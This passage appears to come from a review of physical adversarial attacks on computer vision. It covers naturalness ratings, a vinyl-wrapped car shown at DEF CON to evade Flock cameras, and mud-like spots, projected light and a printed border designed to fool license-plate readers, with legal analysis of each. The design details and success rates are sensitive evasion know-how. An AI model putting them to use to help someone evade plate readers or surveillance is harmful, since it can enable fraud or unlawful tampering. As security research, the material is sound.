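The last column comes from 504 real photographs, which people rated in the same way. The network was the best predictor in both tests, but its lead over SSIM, a formula that needs no training, shrank from 0.29 to 0.07. The network's correlation of 0.43 is too weak for it to replace a panel of people, but it might help a designer discard the worst candidates before a proper study.

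LPIPS did worst, although researchers had found it a good guide to the naturalness of digital attacks. On real photographs, it tended to rank less natural pictures as more natural. Li and colleagues think adversarial patterns may disturb the networks inside such measures as well as the model under attack. Mangal and colleagues raised the same concern about learned measures in general. Li and colleagues advise against using either SSIM or LPIPS for physical objects, but recommend SSIM if there is no better option.

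### Why the scores don't compare

Two of these studies ranked the same attacks differently for naturalness. Participants in Wang and colleagues' 2021 study rated the team's own pattern most natural, 17 points ahead of MeshAdv in second place. In the PAN ratings, MeshAdv came first. Three people worked on both the 2021 attack and PAN, so rivalry between teams doesn't explain the difference. The studies used different participants, scales and viewing conditions, any of which could have changed the order.

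| | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | Everyday objects | A simulated car | A simulated car |
| Answer | Natural or not | Score from 1 to 10 | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Unaltered version included | No | No | Yes |
| Reported result | Share of judgements | Unexplained percentage | Average rating |

Converting all the results to percentages only hides the fact that they aren't comparable. The plain car's rating of 3.93 becomes 78.6% if divided by 5, or 73.3% if 1 is treated as 0% and 5 as 100%. Either way, Duan's altered backpacks and mailboxes, at 80.7%, would seem more natural than the plain car. The clothing and road-sign ratings have the same limitation.

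Ratings also depend on what else is in the set, so a mediocre pattern will score higher among garish ones than among plain cars. The most useful figure is therefore the gap between a pattern's rating and that of an unaltered control that the same people rated in the same session, which only PAN provides. A harmless paint job is an even better control for telling whether people notice the attack or merely dislike decorated cars.

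Attack strength is easier to standardise than people's ratings of naturalness, because a simulator can repeat a test exactly, while a new panel of people will always differ somewhat from the last one. *PADetBench* (2024) runs 23 physical attacks against 48 object detectors under matching simulated conditions, with more than 8,000 evaluations.

### The wrapped Toyota

In August 2026, a real car with an adversarial pattern attracted wide press attention. Bill Swearingen, who runs a project called noRecognition, showed a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a patterned vinyl wrap at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, helped to wrap the car. The pattern was meant to stop the software in a Flock Safety camera from recognising that a car was there at all. Flock Safety's systems record a vehicle's make, model, colour, damage and decals as well as its plate.

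The vehicle wrap's pattern has no limits on its appearance. noRecognition designs its patterns for function, not looks, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) compared the wrap to a 1990s jet-ski brochure and said every driver on the road would notice it.

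Swearingen said that when the car drove past the camera, the software didn't classify it as a car. "We proved it was effective," he told a reporter, and TechSpot repeated the quote. That was his own account of a single test with one camera. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* pointed out that nobody had published an independent audit, the raw logs or a full video.

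Some reports made the result sound broader than Swearingen did. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) said the patterns had defeated 11 algorithms and could therefore fool Flock cameras, police body cameras and devices running the face-recognition service Clearview AI. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but was still looking for one pattern that worked on many models at once.

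The project's own figures are also more modest. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the 31.7 million tests were digital, with printing and filming simulated, and that the testers had full access to the models. The best pattern escaped a detector taken from a real camera in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. If a car had that chance at each camera independently, it would get past all of five cameras about 9% of the time.

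Carscoops covered the car again in September, reporting on Donut Media's tests. Without the wrap, the Flock camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera would not save a photograph if its confidence was below 75%, so the team needed to lower it below that threshold.

| Car | What the camera did |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected the car with over 90% confidence |
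| Body wrapped | Still detected it, at some moments as if there were no pattern |
| Body and windows wrapped | Failed to trigger |

Carscoops attributed the second result to the cameras also detecting details such as the wheels and the car's heat, and described the final success as barely beating the camera. Donut Media had worked with Swearingen on the car, so this wasn't an independent test either, though the team reported a failure that made its own product look worse. It isn't clear whether these runs were separate from the August demonstration. If they weren't, or if the car in Las Vegas also had covered windows, the original claim depended on the coverings, which the first reports didn't mention.

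Covering the windows is a serious drawback because the driver can't see out of them. Windows are also subject to rules that don't apply to bodywork. Centrum.cz notes that Czech law doesn't directly forbid an adversarial pattern on the body, but requires front side windows to let through 70% of the light and windscreens 75%. Owners must also register a change of colour within ten days.

The car can still be obvious to anyone who looks at the footage. Bitdefender, a security company, wrote that a person watching the video would see a car, and Carscoops thought the Yaris would be easy to pick out from a million others. That may be acceptable to a driver who only wants to stay out of an automatic database, but one worried about being remembered by a witness or police officer would do better in a plain grey hatchback. The wrap could also help software identify the car, because it is unusually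 distinctive and Flock's system records decals and other distinguishing marks.

Even a well-tested pattern may stop working when the software changes. The security writer Bruce Schneier gave this warning about anti-surveillance clothing in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the day before the demonstration. He added that he didn't want people to rely on such products by mistake. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. But whenever a camera records the wrapped car, its operator gets a picture of the pattern.

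## Marks and light on license-plate characters

A license plate exists only to be read, and changing one character can turn it into another car's number. Designers of adversarial marks therefore have less freedom on the characters than almost anywhere else on a vehicle.

### How a plate reader works

A plate reader finds the license plate in a camera image and converts its characters to text. According to *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), governments, communities and businesses widely use plate readers to identify and track vehicles.

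Jiamsuchon, Suaboot and Rattanavipanon (2023), in *On the feasibility of attacking Thai LPR systems with adversarial examples*, describe the traditional method of reading plates, in which the system locates the plate, cuts it into single characters, and classifies each one. Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues (2026), in *LPLCv2*, report a shift towards networks that read the whole plate at once, partly because plate layouts differ so much between countries.

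*LPLC* (Wojcik, Lima and colleagues, 2025) reports that under ideal conditions the best systems find over 95% of plates and read over 90% correctly. It also reports that plate readers often give a wrong number with high confidence when most characters are clear and one or two are not.

One wrong character spoils the whole result. If a system reads each character correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it reads a plate of n characters correctly with probability

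$$P(\text{plate correct})=q^{\,n}$$

If a plate reader recognizes each of seven characters independently with probability 0.99, it has about a 93% chance of reading the whole plate correctly. If an attacker lowers the probability to 0.1 for one character, that chance falls to about 9%.

A wrong character on a license plate is harder for people to correct than one in ordinary writing, because there is no spelling or context to help and the result is often a number that could belong to another car. Software can still catch the mistake by looking up the number and comparing the registered make, model and colour with the car in the picture. Wojcik and colleagues used this check to correct their own transcriptions.

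The law also limits what drivers may do to a plate. Article 11 of China's road traffic law requires drivers to keep plates "clear and intact" and forbids purposely covering, staining or damaging them, according to the translation in China Daily's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (2015). Two of the attacks below come from China, and they deal with such rules very differently.

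### Spots that pass for mud

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Spot Evasion Attacks*, designed marks that look like splashes of mud. Some drivers already leave mud on their plates deliberately, which the team calls obviously illegal but very difficult for police to deal with, since mud also gets there naturally. The team therefore accepted a spot if police could not easily tell that it was deliberate.

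The team fixed the colour of the spots in advance, because a computed colour would not match real dirt, and marked only one character on each plate. They also limited the size of the spots, because people would notice a large one and suspect tampering, while a very small one would not fool the plate reader.

The experiments used 60 pictures of single letters, ten each of A to F. The target was HyperLPR, an open-source reader for Chinese plates.

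| Share of the letter's picture covered by the spot | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | no more than 70% |
| 1.2% | 83% |
| 2.3% | 93% |

The 93% is 56 of the 60 pictures, achieved with the brightest spots. The darkest spots of the same size succeeded 75% of the time. White specks don't look much like mud, so 75% is probably a better estimate of how often an attack that resembles dirt would succeed.

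Qian and colleagues claim that people almost ignore the spots, but they report no test on people. Their explanation of the attack also gives a reason to doubt that the letters stay legible. They point out that a spot in the middle of a D makes it more like a B, and offer this as a clue to how the network recognises letters. But a person looking from a distance might also read a B, in which case the spot has changed the number for people too, as paint would.

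The experiments also began with neatly cropped letters. The team left the effects of lighting, camera angle and visibility to later work, so the success rates are little guide to results on a muddy plate on a moving car.

### Marks chosen for a small image error

Shrestha, Khakurel and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks*, used a numerical limit instead of requiring marks to look like realistic dirt. They studied Nepal's embossed plates, which have raised characters and one-way screws to prevent tampering. They cut 1,057 characters out of pictures of 160 vehicles and trained a classifier that read 99.5% of its test characters correctly.

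They then drew a line or circle on each character and enlarged it only until the classifier made a mistake. The classifier read just 24% of the resulting images correctly. To judge how unobtrusive the marks were, the team used the mean squared error between the original and the altered picture:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i^2$$

N is the number of pixel values and δ is the change to each one. Circles had the lowest average error, so the team concluded that circles were best for an inconspicuous attack.

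| Mark | Average error | Success against the original classifier | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | 799 | 75.6% | 56.1% |
| Vertical line | 859 | 75.9% | 22.0% |
| Circle | 562 | 76.1% | 63.4% |

The mean squared error is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so it has the same weakness as the norm. If the tail that turns an O into a Q changes 1% of the picture by 200 levels, the error is 0.01 × 200² = 400. By this measure, the forged letter is less conspicuous than the average circle.

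The error also doesn't account for what a mark hides. The team let a horizontal line grow to half the height of the picture if the classifier kept reading the character correctly. A bar that thick could cover most of a digit. The study didn't test human readers, so it doesn't show how many of the marked characters remained legible.

The last column of the table gives results for a defence. The team retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean and randomly marked characters, and it then read 99.7% of the earlier adversarial images correctly. They concluded that such systems could come close to complete resilience. But those images had been computed against the old classifier. When the team attacked the retrained one directly, circles still succeeded 63.4% of the time.

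### A plate that looks right and gives a valid number

Jiamsuchon and colleagues require an altered Thai plate to look similar to the original to people and to make the plate reader return a wrong but valid number. Software or a police officer could easily spot a malformed number, which would draw attention to the car.

The second requirement applies to the machine's output, but it is also meant to keep people from becoming suspicious. In the experiments, the team counted any two Thai consonants followed by four digits as valid. A real system could check whether the number had been issued and whether it belonged to a similar car, which would make the requirement much harder to meet.

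To test the first requirement, the team interviewed people at their university, asking whether all the characters in an image were legible and what number they could read. An attack counted as successful only if the participant said yes and gave the original number. This is stricter than the tests in the spot and geometric-mask studies, which counted an attack as successful whenever the machine made a mistake.

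The team altered 100 computer-generated plates and tested them on Tesseract, an open-source text recogniser that many plate readers use. The success rate was 70% with one altered version per plate. It rose to 91% when the program made ten versions of each plate and a person chose the one most like the original.

The team says that its method always produces an image that the machine reads as a different valid number. If so, the 30 failures in the first test were all images that people misread or found illegible, and a test of the machine alone would have counted every attempt as a success.

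The interviews tested only whether people could read the plates, so a plate with obvious blotches could pass. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and the team never printed the plates.

### How to measure legibility

Researchers who study altered text have developed a more systematic test of legibility. People sometimes replace letters with similar-looking symbols to get a message past an automatic filter while keeping it readable. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) calls such text legible if a literate person can decipher it.

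Participants saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and said which was more legible, or that both or neither were legible. The final dataset has 21,660 pairs based on 7,600 words. Three people judged each test pair. All three chose the same answer for 49.1% of the pairs, two agreed for 43.6%, and all three disagreed for 7.3%, which the researchers removed.

The team used these answers to train a network that gives each altered word a score s. A score above 0 means that the network considers the word legible. The difference between two scores gives the probability that people would find the first version easier to read:

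$$P(\text{first more legible})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

For example, scores of 2 and 1 mean that both versions are legible and that there is a 73% chance that people would prefer the first.

The network's F1 score for recognising legible words was 0.91. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the network accepts illegible words or rejects legible ones. Labelling every word legible would have scored 0.68. The network's score dropped to 0.73 on more heavily altered words.

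A formula that predicted legibility from the number of altered letters and how far each was from the original agreed with the researchers' own judgements only 56.7% of the time. Comparing the letters' pixels directly did much better, with an F1 score of 0.85, but the score fell to 0.58 on the heavily altered words. Similarity to the original is therefore some evidence of legibility, but it is least reliable for large changes.

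The trained network shouldn't be used to judge license plates. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because a bad alteration can look like a different valid word. Someone who sees "ban" can't tell that it was supposed to be "man". Similarly, almost any character on a plate can be altered to look like another valid character. A plate study can still hide the original, ask people to write down what they see, and require every character to be correct.

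A legibility test also needs more than one judge. Wojcik and colleagues had one person sort 12,687 Brazilian plates into four levels: perfect, good, poor and illegible. They acknowledged that the labels were subjective. When they revised the dataset for *LPLCv2*, they moved 787 of the 1,604 illegible plates to "poor" because they had verified the text.

People and machines also differ on plates that nobody has tampered with. The 2026 description defines poor plates as having distorted characters that people can still identify unambiguously. Under the original labels, the best machine read 72% of poor plates correctly, compared with more than 90% of good and perfect ones. The human labels may somewhat overstate how legible the plates are to people, since the team could check its readings against vehicle records. Still, a study of altered plates needs unaltered ones as a control, just as a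 study of patterned cars needs a plain car.

### Light instead of paint

In *RoLMA* (2019), Zha, Meng and colleagues assumed that the law forbids drivers from covering, marking or altering a plate in any way, even invisibly. This ruled out mud, stickers and faint printed patterns, so they used small lamps to cast spots of light, which leave no mark on the plate once the lamps are off.

Zha and colleagues expected the same choice to make the attack inconspicuous. Sunlight, street lamps and a car's own plate lamp all light up plates, so people would find it hard to tell where a spot of light came from. They also reasoned that if people could still read the plate, the light would "likely not incur a violation of laws".

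The attack was white-box and, like the spot attack, was aimed at HyperLPR. The team first drew the light on 2,000 digital images, half of them photographs of real plates and half computer-generated. A targeted attack had to make HyperLPR return one particular wrong number, while an untargeted attack could produce any valid wrong number.

| Images | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
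| Real plates | 92.60% | 99.70% |
| Computer-generated plates | 85.70% | 94.90% |
| Average | 89.15% | 97.30% |

The computer-generated plates were harder to attack than the photographed ones because they were sharper. Many of the photographs were blurred or of low quality, which lowered the plate reader's confidence even before the team added any light.

As a control, the team put random spots of light on the same 2,000 images. HyperLPR still read 96.95% of them correctly, and the random light fooled it in only 1.90% of cases. The calculated arrangement clearly mattered, but the random spots also varied in number, size and brightness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their position. This is still stronger evidence than many appearance studies provide. When Wang and colleagues painted a simulated car, for example, a harmless picture alone caused much of the drop in one classifier's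 accuracy.

For the physical test, the team lit the plate of a parked car and filmed it from 2 to 3 metres away. The camera moved up to 30 degrees to either side, and in a second video it pointed down at the plate from 45 degrees. The two videos had 1,600 frames. The team discarded the blurred ones, and HyperLPR misread 843 of the remaining 922 (91.43%).

This shows that the attack can work with a real camera and despite some changes of viewpoint, but not that 91% of plates are vulnerable, because all the frames came from the same car and consecutive frames are nearly identical. The conditions resemble the entrance to a car park more than a motorway, where cars move fast and pictures may be blurred. The paper also doesn't report how bright the surroundings were, which matters because a spot of light that stands out at dusk may disappear in sunshine.

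Zha and colleagues reported the problem to the company behind HyperLPR, which acknowledged that it was important. The researchers concede that a plate reader that filters out visual noise may recover the correct number, and they recommend a second form of identification for tasks such as letting cars into a car park. Digital license plates, which use an electronic display, also allow reversible changes, as lamps do. In *CIAplates*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that these plates can be misused to mislead plate readers and that countermeasures are practical.

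### What people saw in the survey

The team tested the light's appearance with an online survey about 20 altered plates. They received 121 responses and removed 20 that were completed in less than a minute or contained the same answer throughout. The remaining 101 participants had a median age of 22, about two thirds were men, and 93.07% had at least a bachelor's degree.

Zha and colleagues report that 93.56% of participants read the plates correctly. That can't be a share of the 101 participants, since 94 people would be 93.07% and 95 would be 94.06%. It does match 1,890 correct readings out of 2,020, the total if each person read 20 plates. The figure is therefore probably the share of readings that were correct, which means about one in 16 was wrong.

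That is a fairly good result for legibility, but the survey included no unaltered plates, so it doesn't show how many of the misreadings were due to the added light rather than to blur in the photographs.

Only 8.23% of answers reported no light spots, although the paper calls the light imperceptible. Among the answers that reported light, 78.32% attributed it to the plate lamp or another ordinary source, so the light was inconspicuous to many people. The other 21.68%, about a fifth of all answers, attributed it to artificial illumination. These figures are hard to interpret because a plate lamp is itself an artificial light.

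The larger problem is that survey participants saw images generated by the attack program, not photographs of the car with its lamps on. Real spots can have uneven edges, reflect off the plate or spill onto the bumper, and the lamps may be visible. The video frames showed that a real lit plate could fool the machine, and the survey showed that people could usually read a simulated one, but neither test measured both on the same plate.

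The participants also differed from the police officers and witnesses who are most likely to need to read a plate. They were young graduates who could study each image on a screen for as long as necessary, while an officer or witness may have a second or two to read the plate of a moving car, possibly in the rain. An officer also knows what plates normally look like and could stop the car to inspect it, and an unexplained set of lamps would then be hard to miss.

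### Whether a readable plate is a lawful one

Zha and colleagues support their legal premise with a report on number plates and cite no statute. Article 11 of the Chinese law, as China Daily reproduces it, forbids purposely covering or staining a plate, which suggests that they were broadly right about physical changes. Putting a sticker or mud on a plate to confuse a camera would break this rule, and so would adding the spots that Qian and colleagues designed, however natural they looked.

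Light is a less obvious case because it doesn't damage the surface, and a court might decide that it doesn't cover or stain the plate either. But the article also requires drivers to keep plates clear, and it states no exception for plates that people can still read. A prosecutor could argue that a plate isn't clear if it is lit to make cameras misread it. The paper cites no case or official guidance that settles the question.

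The answer could also differ elsewhere. Texas law, for example, specifically addresses illuminated devices on plates. Some other rules depend on what a camera can record, and a survey of human readers couldn't show that a device complies with them.

Switching off the lamps makes the attack harder to prove, but it doesn't make the earlier use lawful. The driver's purpose may matter too. In one of the paper's scenarios, the attacker parks for free by making a car park's reader mistake the car for someone else's. A driver who did that could be accused of fraud even if no license-plate rule prohibited the light.

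## A printed border around the plate, and Texas law

An adversarial pattern printed around a license plate leaves every character uncovered. Nikhil Kalidasu and Sahana Ganapathy of the University of Texas at Austin used this design in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* because they wanted an attack that would be lawful in Texas. Their border makes a plate reader miss the plate or misread it.

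They required the attack to be legal because police may struggle to stop one that breaks no clear law. Until legislators acted, operators would have to make their plate readers harder to fool. Rules vary widely by place, so the pair considered only Texas. They also wanted the attack to cost less than $100, need little technical knowledge and work outdoors.

The need to comply with Texas law ruled out most earlier designs. Stickers and imitation mud go on the plate itself, and the law explicitly covers illuminated devices, such as the lamps in *RoLMA*. Another team had already tried an adversarial border, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy note that the team tested the physical version on only one picture, taken in ideal conditions.

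### The wording of section 504.945

Section 504.945 of the Texas Transportation Code prohibits displaying certain kinds of license plate on a vehicle. The current wording is in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2195*, a 2023 act. A 2026 copy of the section, Counsel Stack's *Wrong, Fictitious, Altered, or Obscured License Plate*, lists no later amendment. Three of the section's paragraphs deal with things added to a plate.

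| Paragraph | What the plate has | When it is an offence |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(5) | Blurring or reflective matter | It significantly impairs the readability of the number or the state's name |
| (a)(6) | An attached illuminated device, sticker, decal, emblem or other insignia that the law doesn't authorise | It interferes with the readability of the number or the state's name |
| (a)(7) | A coating, covering, protective substance or other material | It distorts "angular visibility or detectability", alters or obscures at least half of the state's name, or alters, covers or obscures the number or the plate's colour |

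Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that a border entirely outside the plate's edges is not a coating, covering or protective substance under (a)(7). They also argue that it isn't a sticker or insignia under (a)(6), because a federal court has held that a license plate frame is not an insignia. They add that courts have found some frames unlawful for covering text, but their border covers none.

They quote (a)(7) without the words "or other material", which are the broadest in the list. A printed border is certainly a material. They could reply that the offence concerns a plate that "has" the material, whereas their border is next to the plate and arguably part of the car.

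The exceptions to (a)(7) make that reply less convincing. They include trailer hitches, towed trailers, wheelchair lifts and bicycle racks, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. None of these is part of a plate, so legislators would hardly have needed to exempt them if (a)(7) applied only to things on the plate itself. Unlike the border, though, all of them can block the view of a plate.

### Court rulings on license plate frames

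The paper cites three cases, Granado, Trevino and Johnson. In each, police stopped a car because of its license plate frame, and the driver argued that the stop was unlawful.

The paper's point about insignia comes from Duhé (2002), in *United States of America v. Gilbert Arreola Granado*, a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Texas. A trooper had stopped a minivan whose license plate frame partly hid the name of the Mexican state that issued the plate, and had found drugs. Duhé read the Texas statute strictly, declined to read "insignia" as including a frame, and excluded the evidence.

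Texas amended the statute in 2003, adding emblems and illuminated devices to (a)(6) and extending (a)(7) to coverings that obscured the plate's letters, numbers, colour or "another original design feature". Garwood (2006), writing for the same court in *United States of America v. Manuel Contreras-Trevino*, then held that a frame can be a "covering" even if it hides only part of the plate. The frame in that case hid the top half of the word TEXAS.

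Garwood wrote that the amendment had undermined *Granado*, but he was discussing coverings and did not address the point about insignia. The pair can therefore still rely on that point. It supports a border with a computed pattern less strongly than it supports an ordinary frame, especially now that the statute also mentions emblems.

*State v. Johnson* has the most authority because the state's highest court for criminal cases decided it. The driver's frame partly hid the word "Texas" and completely hid the nickname "Lone Star State" and a picture of a space shuttle. Keller (2007) held that obscuring any part of the original design, including the picture, was an offence. Kalidasu and Ganapathy summarise Trevino and Johnson as making a frame illegal if it covers any legible text, but their summary omits pictures.

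Judge Cochran agreed with the result but called the statute "an uncommonly bad law" because it let police stop most drivers in Texas. Later that year, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 369* removed the words about design features and allowed a frame to hide less than half of the state's name. The present law is therefore more lenient on those points than the pair's summary, though the change doesn't affect a border that hides nothing.

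A later ruling supports the pair's view of what it means to obscure a plate. In the Texas Court of Appeals' *Armin Martinez v. The State of Texas* (2016), a frame partly covered five of the eight letters in ILLINOIS. The driver wanted the court to measure whether the frame covered half the area of the name. The judges upheld the stop and instead used a dictionary definition of "obscure", to conceal or hide from view, which a border beside the plate does not do.

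However, a driver can break the law even if everyone can read the plate. In *The State of Texas v. Elijah Joel Robinson*, Walker (2024) considered a tinted plastic cover that changed a plate's colour. The officer had read every letter and number while driving, but Walker held that the officer still had good reason to stop the car, because altering the colour is an offence even if the plate is easy to read. The border doesn't change the plate's colour, so this rule doesn't apply to it.

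### Visibility and detectability

Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't discuss the statute's ban on material that "distorts angular visibility or detectability", which may be the greatest problem for them. The statute already contained those words at the time of *Granado*, but Duhé considered only angular visibility. Section 504.945 doesn't define either term.

A plate reader must detect a plate before reading it, and the pair designed their border to interfere with both steps. In physical tests, the disruption version lowered the detector's confidence by 17.8% on average. If "detectability" includes detection by a camera, their own measurements would support a prosecution. That reading is reasonable, because "visibility" already covers what people can see and "detectability" presumably adds something. *Obscured License Plates* (Kerner, 2025) quotes Florida's 2025 statute to police agencies, and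 that statute also lists legibility separately from detectability.

The defence would also have good arguments. "Angular" may describe both words, which would limit the offence to things that hide a plate from certain angles, and the border worked about equally well from every angle. A prosecutor would have to show, too, that the border is a covering or other material that the plate "has". Keller recognised that courts should resolve doubts about such statutes in favour of the accused, but added that they can't ignore plain wording. She thought it reasonable to forbid accessories that affect a plate's function even slightly.

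The same uncertainty affects (a)(6), which prohibits interfering with "readability". The border doesn't affect readability for people, but it clearly does for a machine.

The claim that the border is street-legal is therefore the pair's own legal argument. That argument is fairly strong if the statute protects only what people can see, and much weaker if it also protects what cameras can detect. In every case from Granado to Robinson, something covered at least part of the plate, so none of these rulings settles the question. The City of Houston (2006) likewise advised drivers about frames that obscure the number or wording. Snopes' *Texas Plates* explained that, under an earlier version of the law, each local police department would interpret it until courts ruled.

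### What the border did to the plate reader

Kalidasu and Ganapathy attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader. They designed one border to cause any failure (disruption) and another to make the reader output a particular wrong number (impersonation). That number differed from the real one by only two characters, so this was a fairly easy kind of impersonation.

They photographed one stationary car from 90 positions, between 5 and 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side. They did this in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lighting, and at night with a flash. They also used a drone to take pictures in sunlight from heights of up to 3.5 metres. For comparison, they digitally pasted the patterns into 358 photographs of the car without a border.

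| Test | Correct reads, disruption border | Correct reads, impersonation border | Chosen number returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 49.2% fewer | 39.8% fewer | 13.8% |
| Best lighting | 60.0% fewer (full sun) | – | 17.8% (dusk) |
| Night with flash | 35% more | – | – |
| Pasted in digitally | 72.5% fewer | 56.7% fewer | 15.9% |

The 49.2% figure is the drop in correct reads compared with having no border, not the share of pictures that the reader got wrong. If a reader normally gets 80 plates out of 100 right, a 49.2% cut leaves about 41. If it takes five independent pictures of each passing car, with a 41% chance of reading each one correctly, it will read the plate correctly at least once 93% of the time. Pictures taken moments apart are not really independent, and the system would have to recognise which reading was right. Even so, halving the correct reads falls far short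 of making a car untraceable.

For the photographs from the ground, the pair used a larger detector than the one they had designed the border against, because the original often missed the plate even without a border. Switching detectors made the test harder, but part of the effect carried over to the larger, related model. The disruption border lowered the original detector's confidence by 20.5% on average and the larger one's by 14.2%.

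The flash result was the opposite of what the pair wanted. With the disruption border, fast-alpr read more plates correctly, missed 44.3% fewer and misread 22% fewer. A license plate reflects a flash back towards the camera, so the characters are bright and easy to read once the software has found them. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think finding the plate was the difficult part, and the border helped because they designed it to draw the detector to the whole area around the plate.

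The study doesn't measure how much staying off the plate weakened the attack, because the pair never tried a version that covered the plate. They do compare their 17.8% for impersonation with the 91.4% from *RoLMA*, which lit the characters directly. Staying off the plate probably explains some of that gap, but the two studies also used different readers and filmed different cars, and the *RoLMA* camera was only 2 to 3 metres away.

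### Why a smoother pattern worked better

Like the eyeglass designers, Kalidasu and Ganapathy penalised total variation to discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. To find out how much the penalty helped, they made borders without it and pasted them into the same 358 photographs.

The full disruption border left 27.5% of the original correct reads. Without the penalty, it left 98.7% more, or about 55% of the original, so it still fooled the plate reader but far less often. The impersonation border failed almost completely without the penalty. Allowing for the camera's angle during the design mattered about as much, since a border made without that step left 107% more correct reads.

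Without the penalty, the optimiser produces a high-contrast speckle that works well in its example photographs but poorly in new ones, a problem called overfitting. With the penalty, it produced larger shapes, which stay recognisable as the view changes. Some resembled a w, a 3, an M or East Asian writing.

The pair believe that the speckled border overwhelms the network's early layers with extreme contrast, while the larger shapes in the smooth border imitate features that the network uses to recognise characters. This explanation fits the look of the patterns, but they inferred it from the results and didn't report measurements of the network's internal responses.

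The smoothness penalty strengthened the attack on new photographs, although designers usually expect a penalty on appearance to weaken an attack. It was therefore hardly a concession to human viewers. It also didn't make the border look ordinary, just as it hadn't made the 2016 eyeglass frames look ordinary.

### Easy to read and easy to notice

The plate stays legible because the mask keeps the pattern off it, leaving the number, the state's name and the plate's colour unchanged. Kalidasu and Ganapathy ran no study with people, but someone who can read the plate without the border can very probably read it with the border. The main doubt is that shapes resembling letters might distract a witness who sees the plate for only a second or two. A timed reading test with and without the border could settle this.

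The border also needs to be inconspicuous, and it almost certainly isn't. The pair write that most adversarial patches, including theirs, "appear very unnatural to the human eye". They mention that this could help defenders, who could look for the pattern itself. Drivers barely notice ordinary frames because they are so common, but that familiarity doesn't hide a strange design, just as it didn't with the eyeglasses.

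The printed border may be lawful in Texas but is easy to notice. Mud spots on the characters are nearly the opposite, since they are unlawful there but may go unnoticed. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suspect that imitation mud may be the hardest attack to deal with, for the same reason that Qian and colleagues chose it.

An officer needs only a reasonable suspicion of an offence to stop a car, and Walker points out that this suspicion can rest on a reasonable mistake about what the law forbids. A driver with an odd pattern around the plate could therefore have to explain it at the roadside even if the pair are right about the statute. If a court disagreed with them about detectability, the fine would normally be at most $200. The court could dismiss the charge if the driver removed the border before the first court appearance, showed that the car was properly registered and paid a fee of up to $10.

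### Limits, defences and the withheld software

The results come from one car, one plate and one open-source reader. The attack doesn't require touching the camera, but it is white-box, so the attacker must first obtain the reader's source code and parameters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim that their borders would work with other plates, vehicles or readers, and they leave infrared cameras to future work. Their evidence supports only the conclusion that someone who obtained a reader's parameters could attack it cheaply without covering the plate.

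The paper suggests several defences but tests none of them. One is to compress each picture and then sharpen it, which removes fine adversarial detail. This may work less well against the printed border, which relies on large shapes that compression tends to preserve.

They think clipping, which limits the strength of the network's internal responses, would probably be enough. Suppose a plate produces a response of 5 and the border produces 50, or about 91% of the total. If the network caps every response at 10, the border's share falls to 67%, and the plate has more influence on the result. A plate reader could also crop the picture exactly to the plate's edges before reading it. That would remove the border from the reading step, though the border might still keep the reader from finding the plate.

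The pair didn't try the attack on commercial plate readers. They withheld their software because they feared that someone could use an AI coding assistant to adapt it to those systems. They also withheld their photographs, which show one of their own license plates. Keeping the code private offers limited protection, because commercial AI tools wrote all of it and the paper describes the method in enough detail for other researchers to rebuild it.

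## British plates that people can read and cameras cannot

It is unclear whether "detectability" in the Texas statute includes detection by a camera. British law avoids that problem with a separate test for cameras. Under regulation 11 of *The Road Vehicles (Display of Registration Marks) Regulations 2001*, a plate that people can read may still be unlawful because of how it appears in photographs.

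The camera test matters because of "ghost plates", which look normal to people but can't be read by cameras that use infrared light. Their materials change how the plate reflects light. They carry no adversarial perturbation, since nobody computes a pattern to mislead a model. But like the mud, lamps and printed border, they raise the question of who must be able to read the plate.

### Two tests joined by "or"

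Paragraph (2) of the regulation forbids any treatment that makes the characters "less easily distinguishable to the eye" or that would "prevent or impair the making of a true photographic image", whether with camera and film "or any other device". Either effect alone breaks the rule. The paragraph doesn't mention the driver's purpose.

The other paragraphs contain outright bans on applying reflective material to any part of a plate, making the characters retroreflective, and giving the surface any design, pattern or texture. A screw or bolt is also unlawful if it changes how a character looks or spoils a photograph of the plate.

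The original version of *The Road Vehicles (Display of Registration Marks) Regulations 2001* already contained both tests, but the ban on patterns dates from November 2002. That ban is the rule most relevant to a computed pattern. A camera can accurately photograph a plate with adversarial marks on it, and the error comes afterwards, when software reads the picture. A defendant could therefore argue that the marks pass the photographic test, but would have much more trouble arguing that they aren't a pattern.

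It is less clear whether Regulation 11 bans a border like the one designed for Texas. The regulation restricts what people do to a registration plate, so it would ban a pattern printed on the plate's margin but might not ban a separate border fixed to the car. It may not cover lamps either, because shining a light on a plate might not count as treating it.

### What the eye sees and what the camera sees

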